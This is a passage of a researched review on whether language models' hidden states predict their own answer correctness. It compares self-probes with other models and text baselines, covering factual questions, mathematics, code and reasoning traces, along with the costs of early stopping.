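Seo and colleagues present the method as a form of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its causes. A full Shapley value averages each cause's contribution over the orders in which the causes could be added. In the example, the signal adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.159 if it comes second, so its share would be about 0.23. For a real model, they can calculate only the second figure, because nobody knows how to separate the model side from the rest of a hidden state and test it alone.

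So subtraction can understate the model's contribution, but it can also overstate it, because sBERT is too small to capture everything in the question. A larger model could represent how famous Jim Carter is without any information about which questions Llama can answer. If sBERT misses his fame and Llama's hidden state includes it, the subtraction counts it as self-knowledge. In the earlier logic experiment, another language model's hidden states did far better than a small text encoder, which shows how much of this information an encoder can miss. The two errors have opposite effects and unknown sizes, so the differences in the table don't measure self-knowledge.

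A simpler result from the same paper is more persuasive. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, which are available before it writes anything. On ParaRel questions from new domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the probe and 0.576 for sBERT. On Mintaka with fewer types and new domains, it reached 0.755, compared with 0.728 and 0.616. A single number can carry little information about a question's subject or format. On the original ParaRel questions, where that information is useful, the average had an AUROC of only 0.692 and the probe did far better. Even so, Llama may give higher probabilities when a question is about something well known, which would also help predict whether other models answer correctly.

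### Letting one model predict another

A stronger observer than sBERT would pick up more of the information in the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used whole language models as predictors. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They gave the predictor the question and the name of the model being predicted, asked whether that model would answer correctly, and took the probability of "yes" as the prediction. They trained each predictor on roughly 10,000 graded questions and tested it on about 3,500 others.

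| Predictor | Subject model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 |

Llama predicted its own success slightly less accurately than Qwen did. The accuracies don't mean much, however, because Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5 per cent, so always predicting success would do about as well as any of these predictors.

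The AUROCs are more useful. Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, by 0.031 when predicting itself but only 0.006 when predicting Llama. To separate self-knowledge from general skill, one can subtract the average cross-prediction AUROC from the average self-prediction AUROC, since each average includes one score from each predictor. The difference is 0.0125 in favor of self-prediction.

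The same calculation gives 0.009 for another of the paper's pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It gives 0.013 for the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared on trivia in 2022. Any one of these values could easily be due to chance, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But all four values are positive, so a very small advantage is at least as plausible as none.

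When the predictors could also see the subject model's answer, Qwen became much better than Llama at judging whether Llama was correct (0.875 against 0.788). Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly, so it can check Llama's answers. This result doesn't show whether a model can predict its own failures before it answers.

A language model trained on other models' results gains more than one that predicts itself. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together and compared it with a copy trained only on the record of the model it had to predict. The AUROCs for predicting Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

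| The predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| The question and the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| The question and the full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Only the first row concerns prediction in advance. In that row, the other models' records added 0.046, several times the advantage of self-prediction in any of the four pairs. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so eight labels measure a question's difficulty better than one.

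Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the shared predictor had eight times as many examples. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the shared predictor's lead fell from 0.033 to 0.018. The predictors in this check saw the full answer.

The shared predictor transferred well to new models. For Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Its calibration transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5 per cent of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. These predictors also saw the answers, and whether an answer looks right is a clue that works on any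 dataset, so the good ranking isn't evidence that question-only assessors would transfer equally well.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) swapped predictors in the same way to study behaviour instead of correctness. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each model behaves. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Routing data from Varshney and colleagues show the same for hidden states and much larger models. They predicted the success of 11 large models using hidden states from six open models outside that pool. The average AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best router using text embeddings. Self-knowledge can't explain any of that lead, because the hidden states came from other models. Of the six, Qwen3.5-122B was the best source for all 11, with an AUROC of 0.844 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4. They also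 found that, for open subject models, another model's hidden states could predict success better than the subject model's own.

### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these could hide privileged knowledge. In their data, two models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics questions. Suppose model B's hidden states contain a signal of B's own success. Since B usually succeeds when A does, an external probe can use that signal to predict A's success. It may then predict as well as the self-probe, even though each model has a private signal that the other lacks.

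The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, each as the subject model and as an outside observer of the other two. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters served only as an observer. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two math datasets (MATH, with 10,000 problems, and GSM1K, with about 1,000). The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the question's last token, taken at every fifth layer, and the main results average the AUROC over those layers.

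On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's hidden states predicted its correctness slightly better than the others did, but they were usually also the best predictor for Llama and Qwen apart from those models' own hidden states. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. On mathematics, probes on the other language models and on the embedding model did as well as probes on the model's own hidden states.

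The researchers then looked only at test questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They kept the probes trained on all kinds of questions. If they had trained new probes on these disagreements, B's success would always have meant A's failure, so a probe on B could have predicted whether A was correct by reversing B's signal.

The next table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best probe on another language model. These figures come from a version of the experiment that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both subject and observer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

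| Subject model | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017* | +0.023 | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.021* | +0.025* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032* | 0.000 | +0.018* | −0.012 | +0.020* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.007 | +0.015* |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022* | −0.006 | +0.015* |

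On the disagreements, the self-probe did better in 11 of the 12 factual comparisons and tied in the other. When only the three smaller models and the embedding model were included, all nine factual differences were significant, and using small neural networks as probes gave the same result. But on the disagreements in MATH, the self-probe did worse for all four models, by 0.004 to 0.011.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 per cent. This is a share of the distance that remains between the external probe and a perfect score:

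(self − external) / (1 − external)

For Gemma on the TriviaQA disagreements, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8 per cent of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. That distance is therefore about 0.50, which puts the external probe's AUROC at about 0.50 and the self-probe's at about 0.53. The same calculation for all TriviaQA questions gives about 0.73 and 0.75. Both probes are close to guessing on the disagreements because this set excludes most questions that are easy or hard for everyone, and correctness on the remaining questions is difficult to predict from any hidden state.

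Averaging over layers understates how large the advantage can be, because on factual disagreements the difference is near zero in the first layers. It becomes reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model and grows towards the end. If each probe uses its best layer, Gemma's advantage on the TriviaQA disagreements rises to 0.081, and Llama's on Mintaka to 0.065. For Qwen-3-32B, the advantage reaches 0.045 on HotpotQA but isn't significant on the other two datasets.

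The growth over layers is consistent with a signal that appears as the model looks up a fact. Another control suggests that names matter a great deal. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept about three quarters of the original probe's advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a little over half on Mintaka. They did no better than chance on GSM1K, a set of word problems, presumably because nouns such as "savings account" don't show how hard the calculation is.

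### Does the test handicap the other model?

Choosing questions on which the two models had opposite results puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer half of the questions correctly and get the same result on 80 per cent of them. Suppose also that each model's hidden state contains a signal that matches that model's success label 80 per cent of the time, and no other information that helps predict success.

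| Predicting A's success | All questions | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on A | 80% right | 80% right |
| Probe on B | 68% right | 20% right |

Over all questions, the probe on B is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because it is right when the models agree and B's signal is correct, or when they disagree and the signal is wrong. On the disagreements alone, a correct signal about whether B will succeed always gives the wrong prediction for A, so the probe on B is right only 20% of the time. Testing only on disagreements therefore widens the gap between the probes from 12 to 60 percentage points, although neither signal has changed.

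Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder questions. They reply that harder questions would lower the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell more. But the handicap would have the same effect, so this reply doesn't rule it out.

The test is still informative. If A's and B's hidden states contained only the same clues about the question, both probes would make the same predictions, and no choice of questions could produce a gap between them. A consistent gap is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain something model-specific about success on factual questions. The size of the gap doesn't show how much a user would gain. The full test sets are a better guide to that, and on them the layer-averaged difference ranged from −0.014 to +0.021.

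Two further comparisons would avoid the handicap. Researchers could train a probe on both models' hidden states together and check whether it predicts A's success better, over all questions, than a probe on B's alone. They could also test the embedding model's probe on the disagreements. An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it has no signal of its own success that selecting the disagreements could reverse.

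The mathematics result is more convincing because the selection favours the self-probe, yet the self-probe still had no advantage on MATH. On the GSM1K problems where the models disagreed, the external probes scored 0.090 to 0.145 higher than the self-probes for the three smaller models when each probe used its best layer, though each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure, which is available to any model, determines how hard it is.

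That may be too strong. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on problems from American mathematics competitions and found separate signals for how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it. The human ratings were much easier to predict, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, against 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. So a problem's difficulty for a model is not the same as its difficulty for people. Another language model might still be able to predict it, since models can share weaknesses that people don't have. A simpler reason for the missing advantage is that the models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on each problem, and the probes read the hidden state before the models had written any of it.

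Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison and found that hidden states still helped tell the right answer from the wrong one, although question features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states when the questions differed. This method can't test prediction before the model answers, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for both answers, so the signal appears only once the model has started writing.

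### Wrong answers that look like recall

If the private signal on factual questions comes from looking up a fact, it should fail when the model looks up the wrong one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each 12,293 unfinished statements made from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

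A model may complete this with "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near Chicago in its training text. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied. Answering "Chicago" here is a different kind of mistake from naming Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing.

The researchers separated the two kinds of wrong answer by stopping later tokens from drawing on the name and measuring how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated wrong ones and 7,381 unassociated wrong ones.

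They then trained separate predictors to tell right answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of both. The AUROCs were:

| Predictor | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state, name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
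| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes were very good at detecting errors made without relevant knowledge (unassociated errors) and poor at detecting errors made by recalling the wrong thing (associated errors). Training Llama to decline questions gave a similar result. When trained on unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that type, along with 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that type.

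The labelling makes the contrast look sharper. By definition, an associated error depends on the name at least as much as a typical right answer does, so the researchers had already selected errors that resemble right answers in this respect. They point out that associated errors and right answers also looked alike on other measurements, such as the effect of corrupting the hidden states. But those measurements are related to the one used for sorting, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

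The last row of the table uses only the number of people who look up a name on Wikipedia, which doesn't depend on Llama's internal workings. It still separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probe's 0.93. Much of what a probe learns about whether a model has a fact could therefore come from how well known the subject is.

Page views do not help with associated errors, which mostly concern popular subjects. For the least-viewed subjects, almost all of Llama's errors were unassociated. For the most-viewed, 14 per cent of all its answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten mistakes were the kind that probes detect poorly. People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so an average over many obscure ones will make a probe look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

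Kazei gives a general reason to expect this limit. A model itself determines whether it refuses to answer, so something in its hidden states must produce the refusal. But whether an answer is correct depends on whether it matches the facts, and a model can give a wrong answer without representing anywhere that it is wrong.

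## What happens when the model works out its answer in steps?

When a model reasons its way to an answer, most of the computation that determines whether it succeeds happens after it reads the question. A prediction made right after the question can still be fairly accurate, probably because it reflects how hard the problem is for the model. The first few dozen tokens of reasoning improve the prediction slightly at best. Better signals come later, when the model has done much of its reasoning.

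### Why recall suits early prediction

A model may already have retrieved the year by the last token of "What year was Thabo Mbeki born?", so its hidden state can reflect whether it has an answer. A model asked to write a program has not written any of it by the end of the request, and it can still make a mistake on any line. This may be one reason the probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia did so poorly on GSM8K.

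*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two large reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. On easy exam questions that mostly need recall, a probe could predict the model's answer from early in the working. On hard science questions with several linked steps, the model seemed to need the working. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) ran a smaller version of the same test on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and did not find the early signal, so the contrast may not hold for small models.

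*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests how little of a calculation may be complete at the start. When a model had to answer straight after the question, it was right 1.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 14 per cent after two steps of working, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent with all of its working.

The chance of success can still be predictable before the model answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and steps fail independently. The model then solves the problem about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If every problem had this same chance of success, even an ideal assessor would give them all the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

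Suppose half of the problems take two steps and half take twenty, and the model solves 90 per cent of the short ones and 36 per cent of the long ones. A predictor that only counts steps would have an AUROC of 0.79, although it can't predict which attempts at problems of the same length will fail. In practice, steps aren't independent. A model that has never learned a method will fail wherever the method comes up, which makes failure easier to predict from the question. A model can also correct an earlier mistake.

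Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, took wrong attempts at hard mathematics problems by two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They restarted the models several times from different points in their working to estimate whether and when each attempt became hopeless. More than half of the wrong attempts were on problems that the model almost never solved when it started again from the beginning. A good assessor could predict those failures from the question. In the other wrong attempts, the model had a real chance of solving the problem at the start. Some of these became hopeless at a particular step, usually a late one, and others were still recoverable at every point tested.

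### Programs that the model has not written yet

In June 2026, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested early prediction on programming tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model, wrote one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40 per cent of the programs passed their tests. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which programs would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881 averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

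Prompt length can be a clue to difficulty, so the study included two controls for it. The first was a predictor that used only length. It had an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers did no better with the same input. The second control removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. The researcher fitted straight lines to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. With this control, the probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842.

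Length therefore explains little of the probe's accuracy, but the controls don't rule out more likely explanations. A task's topic and wording also indicate how hard it is, and another language model might rank the tasks just as well from the same prompts. The study tested neither another model nor a predictor based on the prompt's words. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and the study didn't check how well those labels alone would predict success. Some of the older tasks and their solutions may also have been in the model's training data.

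Another possibility is that the probe partly predicts which programs will be long. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and a program cut off at that limit would fail however good it was. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that a 224-token limit lowered a model's apparent accuracy on GSM8K to 61 per cent. With a 448-token limit, 94 per cent of its readable answers were correct.

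Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench and included a predictor based on word frequencies. They counted a task as a success if at least one of five programs passed, and chose tasks by date to limit the effect of memorized solutions.

| Subject model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, word frequencies | AUROC, prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
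| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Prompt length predicted about as poorly here as in the June study, but word frequencies came close to the probe for two models and beat it for the third, the reasoning model. A similar text-based predictor might have closed most of the gap in the June study too.

Longer reasoning also seems to make success harder to predict from the start. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium to high, the probe's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64. The AUROC of predictions from word frequencies fell from 0.68 to 0.63 to 0.58, so the question's text also became less informative. On 2,975 competition problems, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. With more time to reason, a model can solve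 problems that look hard, and its remaining failures may depend more on what happens during the reasoning.

### Does some of the reasoning help?

If failures arise while the model is working out its answer, a probe should be more accurate once that work has started. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested this with two small models and three sets of mathematics problems. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the question and after each tenth of the written solution. As a text-only baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on vectors from BERT, a much older and smaller language model. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

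| Subject model and problems | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | Probe, halfway | Probe, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
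| Mistral 7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

Giving the probe half of the solution improved its results by at most 2.4 percentage points, and in one case made them worse. Each test set had 1,000 solutions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The clearest gains came only when the probe had the full solution and was therefore judging a finished answer.

The probe could make useful predictions before the model had found its answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama 30 per cent of the way through its solutions to 100 olympiad problems and told it to answer at once. Only 21 of these answers matched the ones it gave when allowed to finish, although the probe's predictions at that stage were 73.8 per cent accurate. (The interruption itself caused some of the mismatches, since only 57 answers matched even after 99 per cent of the solution.) The probe was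 therefore probably relying more on the problem's difficulty than on an answer the model had already found.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that, after four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.84. David concludes that reasoning models assess their own chances almost immediately, but the probe may instead have detected how difficult the problems were. Half of the problems came from the two easiest levels of the collection and half from the two hardest. The main model studied, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1 per cent of the easy ones and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, which could still reflect finer differences in difficulty.

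In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared a probe of the model's hidden state with a text classifier after the first step of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.787 and the classifier's was 0.59. The researchers take this gap as evidence that the model detects errors without revealing them in its text. However, the classifier used only word frequencies from the first step, while the hidden state also reflects the question, so the probe could have scored higher by recognising hard problems.

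### Two answers to the same question

A cleaner test compares a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Any predictor that uses only the question gives both attempts the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how these pairs contribute to an ordinary AUROC:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

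Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy question, with nine successes, and ten at a hard one, with one success. This gives 100 success-failure pairs. An assessor that always scores the easy question higher gets 81 pairs right and one wrong, and ties on the 18 pairs from the same question. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though it can't distinguish between attempts at the same question. With only one attempt per question, as in David's study, λ is zero and the AUROC doesn't measure how well a probe can make that distinction.

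Bulut rebuilt David's test using public data with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to David's figure. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. A new probe, trained on differences between attempts at the same problem, reached at most 0.556.

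The early signal was therefore almost entirely about the problem. In a separate analysis of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each attempt's result from the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually only one other attempt. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question's text or the hidden states.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (July 2026, substantially rewritten in November) found a larger signal within questions. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The model tested, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. It made four attempts at each logic question, using given facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

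An earlier version of the test gave the probe everything before the line labelled "final answer", but by then the model had already stated the correct conclusion in 56 per cent of attempts. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out attempts in which the model had already answered. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be correct was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

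The researcher then compared the probe with DeBERTa, a text model fine-tuned to predict success from the question and the same 48 tokens, and with simple features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The researcher ran another test on a second set of 1,164 harder questions.

| AUROC | First set, all attempts | Second set, all attempts | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
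| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned text model | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Simple features | 0.686 | 0.681 | 0.52 |

(On the second set, the simple features also include token probabilities, which can differ between attempts.)

Across different questions, the text model did about as well as the probe, and so did the simple features on the second set. When a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question were compared, the simple features were nearly useless, but the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. The start of the reasoning therefore contained information about the attempt as well as the question.

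Most of that information was visible in the text. On the second set, the fine-tuned model nearly matched the probe within questions, and a simple word-frequency classifier was right on 75 per cent of the same pairs. On the first set, predictions from the hidden states scored 0.096 higher than the fine-tuned model's within questions when the researcher scored every question with a predictor that hadn't trained on it, but the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead on the 57 pairs reserved for testing. It is still unsettled whether hidden states predict correctness better than a good text-based model within questions.

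The signal may also be rather specific, since the probe seems to detect attempts that will rush to an answer. In 78 per cent of the second set's pairs, the wrong attempt gave its answer sooner than the right one. The probe was right on 76 per cent of those pairs and 52 per cent of the others. Similarly, Bulut found that most of the signal within problems came from three of the 22 problems, and in two of those three the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

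It also did not appear clearly elsewhere. The probe was right on 57 per cent of pairs for a closely related model and 53 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, and either figure could be due to chance.

### The price of waiting

Predicting after 48 tokens still takes little computation. If the full answer would take 5,000 tokens, stopping there avoids generating about 99 per cent of them. The stronger signals come much later, when stopping would save almost nothing. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, predicted Llama 3.1 8B's success on GSM8K with an average AUROC of 0.63 from the first two steps and 0.83 from the last step and the moment before the final answer.

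Suppose a full answer takes one unit of compute, the model fails on 40 per cent of questions, and neither of two predictors rejects any correct answers. A predictor that catches half of the failures before the model starts saves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 units per question. One that catches 80 per cent of them halfway through the answer saves only 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16 units, but it lets through 8 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 20. The later predictor is the better choice if preventing a wrong answer is worth more than a third of the compute for a full answer.

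A late signal can also save money by stopping attempts that have already succeeded. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then continue to check it or try other approaches. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. Stopping once the probe's score was high enough cut token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. Boppana and colleagues cut it by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

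Even at the end of the reasoning, hidden states may add little information beyond the text. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, a hidden-state probe on the finished reasoning had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Among the larger model's attempts that had become hopeless at a single step, the probe gave 81 per cent at least a 50 per cent chance of success.

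Someone who can wait for several finished answers can also check whether they agree. In the looped-model study, adding the early probe did not measurably improve a predictor that already used this agreement and the length and probability of each answer.

Predictors that use the reasoning also lose some of the advantages of an assessor. They need access to the model's reasoning steps or hidden states, and they can't be used to choose between models until at least one has started working on the question.
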